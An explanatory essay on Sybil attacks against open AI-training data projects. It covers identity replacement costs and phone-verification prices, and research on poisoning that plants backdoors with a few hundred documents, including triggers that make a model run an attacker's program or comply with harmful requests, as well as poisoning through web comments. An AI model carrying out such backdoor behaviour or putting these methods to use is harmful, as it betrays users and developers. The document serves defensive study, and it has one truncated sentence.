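# Sybil attacks on open data contribution for AI training, and the limits of blacklisting

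## How open data contribution works and why it relies on identities

Open data contribution is the practice of letting people outside an organisation supply the material from which an AI model learns. Volunteers record their voices for speech recognisers, chatbot users rate answers, website owners publish text that crawlers copy, and owners of phones or graphics cards carry out part of the training. The organisation running the project rarely meets these people and instead deals with *contributor identities*. A contributor identity is whatever the pipeline treats as one source, such as an account, a cryptographic key, a device, an internet address or a web domain. An *operator* is the person or group that controls an identity, and one operator can control several.

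Some malicious operators use *data poisoning*, which means placing data in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. The change can be general, or it can be a *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Projects defend themselves largely by tracking how each identity's contributions have turned out, which gives the identity a *reputation*, and by putting the worst offenders on a *blacklist*, a list of identities whose contributions they refuse. Because both defences apply to identities, an operator can escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, which is called *whitewashing*. An operator who poses as many independent contributors is mounting a *Sybil attack*.

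*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) took the attack's name from *Sybil*, Flora Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur had peer-to-peer storage in mind, where a system keeps copies of a file on several machines so that the file survives if one machine fails. The copies give no protection if all the machines belong to one owner. A training project that asks three contributors to check the same label similarly assumes that they are three different people.

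### Examples and labels submitted to a project

Common Voice, a collection of read speech for training speech recognisers, is a simple example of open data contribution. According to Mozilla, the foundation that runs it, contributors propose short sentences, and two people must accept each one. Volunteers then record themselves reading the sentences, other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text, and the foundation publishes the result every three months. The English part of Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* holds 2,541,751 clips from 98,579 speakers.

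Each contributor in this pipeline is a user identifier. In the Kabardian part of Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), which covers a language of the Caucasus, every clip comes with the sentence, a scrambled code for the user, the number of votes for and against, and the speaker's age, gender and accent if the speaker chose to give them. Creating an account takes a username, an email address and a password, but Mozilla doesn't require an account for recording or validating. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open projects, said the same in an entry dated February 2026. The "speakers" in the totals are therefore best read as identifiers, since somebody who records on two devices without logging in may well count twice.

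Each identifier matters more when a collection has fewer contributors. The English speakers average about 26 clips each, while the 347 Kabardian speakers average about 486. Almost a quarter of the Kabardian recordings came from just 26 speakers, all in their fifties. Losing or corrupting a handful of identities could badly distort the Kabardian collection but would barely affect the English one.

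Projects can use the same identifiers to remove bad contributions. In *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices*, a volunteer called Libra reported on the project's forum that they had checked between 100 and 200 Russian clips and informally estimated that 40 to 50 per cent were computer-generated voices. The contributors may not have been malicious, since one had apparently thought synthetic voices were a welcome feature. Libra suggested removing every recording from the user identifiers behind the reported clips, provided the clips did come from the same accounts. This combines a blacklist with *retroactive removal*, the deletion of a blocked identity's earlier contributions from the training set. It works only while recordings remain linked to identities. Mozilla warns volunteers that once they delete their profile, it can no longer connect their recordings to them,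 and the anonymised recordings stay in the database.

### Ratings and chat feedback

A rating is a judgement on somebody else's data or on a model's output. Common Voice votes are ratings, and two rejections send a clip to a separate subset of the release. The rule refers to two people, but the software can count only identities. The published table of clips gives the number of votes each way but not who cast them. A researcher who downloads the collection can therefore remove a suspect speaker's clips but not a suspect voter's votes, though Mozilla may keep its own records of who voted.

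Chatbots gather ratings on a larger scale. A user presses a thumbs-up button or picks the better of two answers, and the developer may store the question, the answers and the choice. Developers commonly use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Each account normally counts as one contributor, or each browser session if the product requires no log-in.

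Raters' influence on a chatbot is easy to underrate because they write none of the text it learns from. Ratings are also harder to assess than recordings, because a preference is an opinion and can't be plainly wrong in the way a transcript can. A project often has little basis for judging a rater except whether they agree with other raters. If one operator controls enough of the raters, the honest ones will look like outliers, and a reputation system based on agreement will lower their scores.

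### Public web text

Crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find, collect web text from public pages. The writers don't sign up to contribute, and most never learn that a model was trained on their words. Far more text is collected this way than volunteers submit. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which about 1.09 trillion were web text from an existing public collection.

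A web crawler can record a page's address, its text and the time of the visit, but seldom anything reliable about the author. The nearest thing to a contributor is therefore the web domain, which often doesn't correspond to one person. A forum or an online encyclopedia publishes thousands of writers under one domain, so blocking it discards a lot of honest text to stop a few bad authors. One operator can also register many domains and replace a blocked one for little more than the price of a new one.

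### Model updates in shared training

In shared training, participants contribute computation. This usually takes the form of federated learning, in which a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it a little on local data and returns the change, and the server averages the changes into a new model. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes an early large system of this kind, which Google built for Android phones. Phones that were idle, charging and on an unmetered connection signalled to the server that they were available, perhaps tens of thousands in a given period, and the server picked a few hundred for each round.

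The designers wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they could not identify users and relied instead on attestation, which checks that the device and the app are genuine. The server kept no log of individual updates, and an optional encryption scheme let it see only their sum. Each genuine phone therefore counted as one contributor, with no history on which to base a reputation. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that a "content farm" could pass the check by using many genuine phones to steer the model, but they put that problem outside the scope of their work.

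Google has since changed the design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, now in use for the Android keyboard, in which phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form. Only programs published in advance and running inside sealed server hardware can decrypt it, and the staff who run the pipeline see only the anonymised results. The older system let each phone contribute once in a set period (144 hours, for example), while the newer one can schedule every phone to take part equally often. These limits exist to protect privacy, but they also restrict how often any one phone can contribute. Because they apply to each phone separately, an operator with a hundred phones can contribute a hundred times as often as someone with one.

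Other projects let strangers contribute powerful hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days using 330 contributor nodes (machines with one graphics card each) and a few of the project's own. A gatekeeper program checked each node's software before admitting it. Monitors then tracked the node's processor use, its bandwidth, the size of its gradients (the raw adjustments to the model) and how often it completed the periodic averaging with other nodes. A node that failed two of its last three averaging rounds shut itself down, but could rejoin through the ordinary admission process. The run recorded 669 joins and 607 departures, so rejoining was routine. This helps machines with bad internet connections, but it would also help an operator intent on whitewashing, or rejoining to escape a bad record.

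Of these shared-training systems, the Covenant-72B run comes closest to a full reputation system. Each participant had an identifier registered on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. A validator tested a sample of the submitted updates by measuring the model's error on small batches of data before and after applying each one, and it kept a ranking of participants that persisted across rounds. It also checked whether each update it tested helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which catches people who copy another participant's work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted.

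Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct identifiers over the run and treated that as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can change owners. That seems to me-

The figure of 70, like any count of accounts, is only partly right. It is too high if one operator held several identifiers. Identifiers may also change hands, and if the ranking follows the identifier, a buyer gets a good reputation without having earned it.

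This kind of open, shared training is spreading, and *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) ranks Sybil attacks among the most critical threats wherever anyone can join under a pseudonym. It gives the example of FLock.io, a platform with more than 700,000 users, though these are identities and not necessarily separate people.

### One contributor, banned and back again

Suppose a project collects labels for photographs of road signs. Contributors sign up with an email address. The project shows each photograph to three accounts and keeps the majority label. An account's score is the share of its labels that matched the majority. After 200 labels with a high enough score, an account may label photographs alone.

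An operator opens an account called heron7 and spends two evenings labelling 200 photographs honestly. The account earns an excellent score, so the project stops double-checking its labels. She then starts labelling certain stop signs as speed limit signs. A spot check exposes her after 300 false labels, and the project blacklists heron7. That night she opens another account, plover3, which has no bad record because it is new.

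To replace the banned account, she needed another email address and two more evenings of honest labelling. The *replacement cost* is everything an operator needs to bring a new identity to the standing the blocked one had. If the project had trusted new accounts from their first label, the replacement cost would have been only the email address. A blacklist blocks future contributions, so her 300 false labels stay in the training set unless the project also removes them. If a model has already been trained on those labels, deleting them will not undo their effect on it.

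### Many at once, or one after another

The woman behind heron7 used her identities one after another so that she could keep contributing after each ban, but she could have used them at the same time to outvote honest contributors. Attackers may do both, though each requires different things of them.

An operator's ability to outvote other contributors depends on the share of accounts she controls at one moment. If she controls a fraction *f* of a large pool and the project draws three accounts at random for each photograph, she has a majority with probability 3*f*² − 2*f*³. With a tenth of the accounts she decides about 3 per cent of the photographs, with three tenths about 22 per cent, and with half 50 per cent. She must therefore pay for many accounts before they become useful, and they leave traces because they are active in the same period and vote alike.

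An attacker can outlast bans with only one working identity at a time. If each identity gets *m* false contributions through before the project blocks it, and each replacement takes effort *c*, then *N* false contributions take roughly *Nc*/*m* effort. At 300 labels and two evenings per account, 3,000 false labels take ten accounts and twenty evenings. The accounts never appear together, so the project can connect them only by comparing a newcomer with its records of people it has banned, and some pipelines keep no such records. Similarly, Douceur proved that a test of computing power can limit how many identities one machine presents at once, but that the machine can pass the test repeatedly for one identity after another.

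An operator can also build up a stock of trusted accounts in advance and use them one at a time. Each account still takes *c* to build, but a ban no longer delays her because the next account is ready.

Better detection lowers *m*, the number of false contributions an account gets accepted before it is banned, and so raises the cost of each one. But as long as some get through before each ban, the cost of an attack is still a multiple of *c*, the cost of a new account, and is close to zero if *c* is. An honest volunteer who loses an account loses years of good standing. Whether a blacklist deters anyone else depends on what they would lose if banned, which the blacklist does not determine.

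## What a new contributor identity costs

A banned operator who wants to continue needs another identity. Douceur concluded that in a large open system where no outside authority vouches for newcomers, testing everyone who joins can't stop one operator from posing as many people. Projects therefore rely on authorities such as phone companies, and a new identity costs as much as getting past their checks. Getting past one very common check, a code sent to a phone number, usually costs well under a dollar.

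### What a project can test without an authority

Douceur's model represents operators as *entities*, each with its own resources, on a network that carries every message to everyone. Honest entities present one identity each, and a dishonest one may present as many as it can. Douceur's assumptions favor the defenders because messages always arrive within a fixed time and nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. An attack that succeeds under these assumptions should be at least as easy on the real internet.

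The first of his four lemmas concerns direct tests. Two identities can prove that they belong to different entities only by doing something together that one entity could not do alone. The test can't require more than the weakest honest participant can manage, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can present ρ identities. Suppose a project gives each newcomer one minute to solve a puzzle that takes a cheap laptop the full minute. An attacker whose machines are 50 times as fast can solve 50 puzzles in that time. If 150 honest contributors use such laptops, the attacker holds a quarter of the 200 identities. A puzzle hard enough to reduce the attacker's number of identities would also shut out the cheap laptops.

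Fifty is a modest value for ρ. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage of fast hardware over an ordinary device at 1,000 to 10 million times for the usual kind of puzzle.

The second lemma is a bigger problem for open data projects. It shows that one machine can pass the test for any number of identities in turn unless the project tests them all at once. With the one-minute puzzle, somebody with one cheap laptop could register 60 identities an hour, or 1,440 a day. Every pipeline with open sign-up has this weakness, because people join whenever they hear of it. The Agora training run, for example, admitted machines as they turned up. To meet Douceur's condition, Common Voice would have to test all its volunteers at the same moment, and test them all again whenever somebody joined.

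Storage is a partial exception. A project can give each identity a large file of random data to store and periodically ask for different excerpts. An attacker with one disc will eventually fail the test for some of its identities, because the space holding one identity's file can't be reused for another's. But the test works only if each file also fills most of an honest volunteer's disc, and few volunteers would accept that.

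A project might also let accepted members vouch for new ones. Douceur's third lemma is that if *q* vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, attackers who can get *q* identities through the direct test can then vouch for an unlimited number more. If the project with the puzzle required three vouchers, its attacker would no longer be limited to 50 identities. The fourth lemma again concerns timing. When honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the minimum resources can use a different name with each group of *q* members. With 100 honest members and five vouchers per newcomer, that makes 20 identities. If each dishonest entity can hold 20 identities, a system that tolerates a third of its identities being dishonest can tolerate only one dishonest entity in sixty.

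Without an authority, a system needs all its entities to have nearly equal resources and everyone to test all identities at once. If it accepts vouching, each newcomer must have more vouchers than the system has dishonest entities. Douceur thought these conditions could not be met at large scale, and nothing about data collection makes them easier to meet. But his result covers only admission. It assumes that a project knows nothing about newcomers beyond the test, and it leaves out what the project later learns from how accounts behave.

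The authority can be informal. Douceur pointed to a storage system that named each machine partly by its internet address and so relied on ICANN, the organisation that oversees the allocation of addresses. Other systems relied on domain names, or on keys that a manufacturer had built into the hardware. He warned designers to keep such reliance in mind, because somebody else's unrelated decision can ruin the scheme. A proposed privacy feature for newer internet addresses would have undone much of the central allocation that the storage system depended on. Systems that use phone numbers or Google's check that a phone is genuine rely on outside companies in the same way. A phone number works as proof of a separate person only as long as phone companies make numbers hard to get in bulk.

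The second lemma also depends on attackers getting their resources back after each test. An attacker can reuse a processor after it solves the puzzle, but not money after spending it. If every check costs money, an attacker can pay for only as many checks as their budget covers, so the limit depends on the price.

### The price of a phone check

Many websites ask a new user for a phone number and send a code to it, assuming that each number represents one person. Businesses with thousands of SIM cards, the chips that give a phone its number, receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. A team at Cambridge has tracked these businesses' prices since July 2024. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, a program collects the price of a code and the number in stock for each combination of country and website, and the team averages the prices, giving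 more weight to larger stocks. The averages describe what vendors offered, which may differ from what customers bought. The first public version covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and territories.

The team identified seventeen vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses five of those according to its methodology, and four at any one time according to the university. So few vendors are a weak basis for a world price, though the researchers chose them partly because they were comparable in quality.

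In December 2025 the team published an analysis in *Science* of prices from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average code cost $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one, $0.26 with an American one, $0.10 with a British one and $0.08 with a Russian one. Worldwide, a code for Meta, Grindr or Shopify averaged $0.08, for X or Instagram $0.10, for TikTok or LinkedIn $0.11 and for Amazon $0.12. Codes for Telegram and WhatsApp cost much more, at $0.89 and $1.02. The index also lists codes for OpenAI, which collects ratings from its chatbot's users.

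Phone numbers from Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. A Japanese number costs about 19 times as much as an American one. The identification rules that contribute to this difference come from telephone regulators, not from the websites that depend on them. Other governments are also tightening their rules. Commsrisk, a news site on telecoms fraud, reported a South Korean plan to require facial recognition for every new mobile line from 23 March 2026, and an Indonesian trial of facial recognition for SIM registration. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. If Japan and Australia are any guide, numbers from these countries should get more expensive.

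That helps a project only if it insists on numbers from those countries. After Russia banned third parties from registering accounts, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries. The Cambridge team also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 12 per cent for Telegram and 15 per cent for WhatsApp, but it found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The team attributes this to the messaging apps displaying the user's number, which means a campaign needs local numbers, whereas a Facebook account can use a number from anywhere. Most data projects resemble Facebook in this respect. If a project accepts numbers from every country, entering it costs about as much as a number from the cheapest one. A Japanese speech collection could insist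 on Japanese numbers, but it would turn away Japanese speakers who live abroad.

Platforms seem to have some influence over the price. The Jerusalem Post reported that, at the index's launch, its price for an American number was about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. Jon Roozenbeek, who led the study with Anton Dek, suggested that WhatsApp might vet its users more strictly. WhatsApp said that it also screens people by technical and behavioural signals. Demand may explain part of the gap too, and nobody has separated its effect from that of vetting.

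A code also doesn't guarantee an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 per cent with another. Much of the difference was due to virtual numbers, which often carry a label that platforms have learnt to block. A number on a physical SIM card is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. If buyers had to pay for failed attempts, each verified account from the first vendor would cost nearly five times the advertised price.

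### One number, several accounts

Sharing also pushes the cost below the advertised price, because one phone number can serve several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the saving. If a resource costs *K* and supports *s* accounts, and each account has a further cost *e* that the operator can't share, an account costs *K*/*s* + *e* instead of *K* + *e*.

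They tried this on prices from 2013 and 2014, taken from an older study of fake Google accounts, the only peer-reviewed source they knew of with a matching set. A single-use code cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42 and could probably support at least five accounts, since phone numbers with five or more accounts held 58 per cent of all abusive accounts at the time. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out programs) added just over half a cent. An account cost about 9 cents with the more expensive card, against nearly 15 cents with its own code. Budgeting one code per account would therefore have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6, or 4.3 with the cheaper card. The cheapest phone-verified accounts on sale at the time cost 8.5 cents, less than a code alone. This is consistent with sellers sharing numbers between accounts, although free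 internet phone numbers could also explain it.

A project can limit how many accounts it accepts per phone number. In this example, a limit of three would have eliminated the saving at the higher card price, at no extra cost to a contributor with one account. At the lower card price, the limit would have had to be one, which is awkward for a family that shares a phone. Raising the price of codes could backfire because it would increase costs for honest newcomers, who buy codes, but not for attackers, who buy cards.

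But no project can limit what happens on other websites. Dek pointed out that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling verification codes for services in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and anything they earn from other platforms is profit. By the time an operator wants an account on a small data project, those sales have probably covered the cost of the card, so the vendor can sell the code for next to nothing.

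TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports that in October 2025, police from four countries, working with Europol, seized some 1,200 devices for running SIM cards in bulk and 40,000 cards. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) adds that the network rented its tools to other criminals. These figures can't be used to calculate the number of accounts per card, because the accounts had built up over time and the 40,000 includes only the cards police found in the raids.

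### What the phone price leaves out

The fee for a code covers only the check at sign-up. To replace a blocked contributor fully, an operator also needs an IP address the project hasn't banned, an account that lasts, and whatever account age and record of good work the project requires before trusting a contributor.

Internet addresses matter because, as Dek noted, some platforms ban the address when a registration fails. Operators can share addresses as they share phone numbers. Tor, a volunteer-run network for anonymous browsing, limits how many relays (the machines that pass traffic along) may use one address, and in 2023 it raised the limit. Maleki and Sainz's group modelled an increase from two relays per address to eight. If an address costs *r* times as much as running a relay, the cost of a large attack falls by a fraction 3*r*/(4(*r* + 2)), which is half when *r* is 4. For the price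 ratios they considered, the saving on an attack aimed at a quarter of one class of relays ranged from 8 to 72 per cent. When several people share a home internet connection, a data project must likewise either turn some of them away or let an attacker share addresses too.

Durable accounts cost more than accounts that have only been created. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, compared the prices of ready-made fake accounts. In 2025, the average price was 0.8 euro cents for an Instagram account, 1.3 for X, 8.6 for Facebook and 71.5 for the Russian network VKontakte. The Instagram price is well below the average price of an Instagram verification code, which suggests that sellers shared phone numbers, used the cheapest countries or sold poor accounts.

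The researchers also bought fake likes and comments and traced them to about 30,000 accounts. Five weeks later, an average of 50.4 per cent of those accounts were gone, with removal rates of 4 per cent on TikTok, 22 per cent on Instagram and 82 per cent on X. At the same removal rate, an operator who needed an X account to last five weeks would pay an average of about 7 cents for each surviving account, rather than 1.3 cents. Idle accounts probably last longer than accounts used to sell likes, so the 7-cent estimate is probably too high.

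The longer an account lasts, the less it costs per use. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki and colleagues calculate that an identity that costs *K* to create and stays active for *T* periods costs *K*/*T* per period. At the Japanese price of $4.93, an account that contributes every week for a year costs about 9 cents a week. If the project bans each account after two weeks, the operator has to keep buying new ones, and the cost rises to nearly $2.50 a week, which is still too little to deter most people.

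In 2022, the security company Trend Micro recommended another way to make the fee recur, by having websites recheck phone numbers from time to time. It observed that services selling codes depend on websites checking a number only once. With repeated checks, a seller would have to keep each number for its customer instead of moving on to the next sale. Honest contributors who had changed their number would also have trouble with these checks.

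The price of an account's age is harder to estimate. An operator can age a thousand accounts at the same time, so waiting adds little expense per account, and the main losses are the delay and the accounts that platforms remove meanwhile. Somebody who can't wait can buy an established account. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 advertisements from eleven marketplaces between February and June 2024 and found a median asking price of $157. The listings totaled more than $64 million, or roughly $1,700 each on average, so a minority of very expensive accounts pulled the mean far above the median. Most of that money presumably pays for followers, which are no use to somebody who wants to label road signs. Sellers may also have settled for less than they asked.

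A record of good work usually has no market price and has to come from labour. A rough formula for the replacement cost is

*c* = (*a* + *hw*) / *p*

where *a* is the money needed to get in, *h* the hours of honest work before the project trusts the account, *w* the value of an hour, and *p* the chance that the account survives that long. It assumes that an account which fails does so at the end, after the operator has spent everything, so it errs on the high side.

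The operator behind heron7 spent two evenings on her record. Suppose that took six hours, she values an hour at $10, and the project now demands a phone code at the American price of $0.26. If every account survives, replacing heron7 costs $60.26, of which the phone check makes up less than half a per cent. If half the accounts fail, the cost doubles. If she has a program that labels road signs correctly, she needs almost no labour, and the replacement cost falls to about 26 cents, or 52 with the failures. Once a machine can do the work, the phone check is nearly the only obstacle left, and it is a weak one. The synthetic voices in Common Voice's Russian collection suggest that contributors already hand such work to machines.

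Identity checks raise *a* instead. Many financial companies must verify their customers' identities, and a platform that pays annotators may ask for similar documents. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that complete "synthetic identities", invented people with enough paperwork to pass such checks, were on sale from $200. That starting price doesn't include passing a skills test or building a record of work. An operator may find it cheaper to rent a real person's credentials.

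The table compares five kinds of identity. "Not priced" means that none of the researchers above put a figure on it.

| Identity | Price of getting in | Who reported it | What the price leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | About half a US cent (2013–14) | Maleki and colleagues, from an older study | Internet address, any record of work |
| Phone-verified account | $0.08 (Russian number) to $4.93 (Japanese number) for the code, 2024–25 | University of Cambridge | Failed attempts, internet address, removals, any record of work |
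| Aged account | $157, median asking price on social media, 2024 | Beluri and colleagues | Good work on a data project; the price includes followers |
| Web domain | Not priced | – | Registration, hosting, text, links that lead crawlers to the site |
| Identity-checked annotator account | Not priced; an invented person alone starts at $200 (2026) | Fadilpašić | Skills tests, a way to receive pay, a record of work |

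The prices come from different years and markets, and the email price is too old to treat as current. The gaps between the rows are wide enough that they would still be there if the prices were considerably off. A project that moves from phone codes to identity checks may raise the price of a new contributor identity several hundredfold, but it also loses volunteers who have no documents or would rather not show them.

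Unlike volunteers, paid annotators receive wages for the honest work that earns the project's trust. If the pay covers the value of their time, the labour term *hw* drops out of the formula. If a program does the labelling, the operator may make a profit while waiting to be trusted. A long probation would then attract the operators it was supposed to keep out, unless the project held back some of the pay until it had checked the work.

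## How much data fake contributors must place

The cost of an attack depends on the price of an identity and the number of identities needed. That number varies with the type of attack. Some attacks work once a fixed number of items is in the training set, however large the set is. Others require a certain share of all the data, or a majority of the votes on an item.

Suppose a project has 10,000 honest contributors who submit 100 items each, and fake accounts work at the same pace. Planting a backdoor that needs 250 items takes three accounts. An attack that needs 1 per cent of the data takes about 100 accounts, and one that needs half the votes takes 10,000. If the project grows to 100,000 honest contributors, the last two attacks need ten times as many accounts, but the backdoor still needs only three.

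### Backdoors that need a fixed number of documents

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data (the bulk text a language model learns from first) assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of it. Large models then look fairly safe, since poisoning even 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens would take a billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

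The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team compared the perplexity of its output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

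The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, which the team added to an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent. It also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller training stage that adapts a model to a task. In that test, the backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The fine-tuning result matters more to most contribution projects because their submissions and ratings usually enter at that stage. Souly and colleagues don't have a settled explanation. They note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution, and suggest that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.

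The experiments left two large questions open. The first is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor. The second is whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents than gibberish, which is about as simple as a backdoor's output can be.

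In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them further on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was designed to make the models download and run the attacker's program when they encountered a trigger. With poison making up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of symbols. The attack was more effective on larger models.

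But 0.1 per cent of that text is about 500,000 documents. With the rare trigger and only 2,500 documents, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contain roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250 longer documents. A similar amount of poison thus gave a dependable backdoor in Souly's study and a barely detectable one in the other, although the weaker backdoor had to survive much more training. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for every behaviour. Hu and colleagues also trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of the text.

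If a fixed number of items is enough, an attacker needs very few identities. The operator behind heron7 placed 300 false labels before her first ban, so a 250-item attack would have succeeded with one account. Retroactively removing banned accounts' items before training makes such an attack much harder, because the attacker then needs 250 items from accounts that nobody has caught.

### Getting poison into web text

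Souly's team put the documents directly into the training set, but an attacker on the open web has to post text where a crawler will find it, and that text then has to get past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of this happening with text posted in the comment sections of other people's websites.

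They took 181,857 pages from a recent crawl by Common Crawl, whose archive supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In saved copies of those pages they replaced the existing comments with their own, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words together. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. General rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8 per cent of the remaining pages, a test for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together the three filters let through 5.5 per cent. The whole chain is

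0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13 per cent of pages (the paper's introduction gives 0.15). That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible for automated commenting. But the calculation assumes that the attacker picks pages without checking them first. Most pages have nowhere to comment, so only about 6,300 of the attempts would end in a posted comment. A program that looked for comment sections first could skip the rest. If it also kept to English pages, it might need to post on only about 2,600, assuming those pages pass the other filters at the same rate.

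However, the two studies are hard to combine this way because the amount of poisoned text per document differs. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, nearly all written for the attack. A comment of 37.5 words adds only about 50 tokens to a page of somebody else's text, so 250 comments contain around 12,500 tokens of poison. That is about a thirtieth of what Souly's team used, and nobody has shown that it is enough for a backdoor.

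The content of the poisoned documents also matters, because some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison and found that gibberish attacks survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, while claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. The backdoor known to work with 250 documents is a gibberish attack, the kind that rephrasing removes most easily.

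They therefore used the company claims to test whether comments can change a model. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then showed each model pairs of sentences that were identical except for swapped company names, and recorded how often it gave the attacker's version a higher probability. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without poison, the figure was 52.5 per cent. It was 63.7 per cent when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, and 71.5 per cent when it made up 0.1 per cent.

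Most of this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains the model on example conversations to behave as an assistant. The table shows the percentage-point change from a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Poison rate | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
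| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. These figures are for text laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. Text without user and assistant labels, which is most like a real comment, had no effect on the largest model after tuning. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they planted an explicit rule linking a trigger to a command. Later training may remove a general leaning towards Boeing more easily than a rule of that kind.

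These results also allow a rough test of whether the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data matters more. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01 per cent and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 per cent both received between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Before tuning, their preferences moved by 9.5 and 11.1 points respectively, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text. That fits Souly's result. Other pairs fit less well. For example, around 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model by only 11.2.

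For the largest model, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments in the finished training set. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to remain, and this would shift the finished assistant by about two points. That seems a small effect for the effort, at least when the goal is to influence opinions about aircraft.

Graf and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses in the estimate. The crawlers and filters that large AI companies use may differ from Common Crawl and Dolma 3's filters. A site may also reject automated comments in ways that don't show in a saved page, which would make 3.4 per cent too high. The team posted comments only on its own test sites, to avoid harming real ones.

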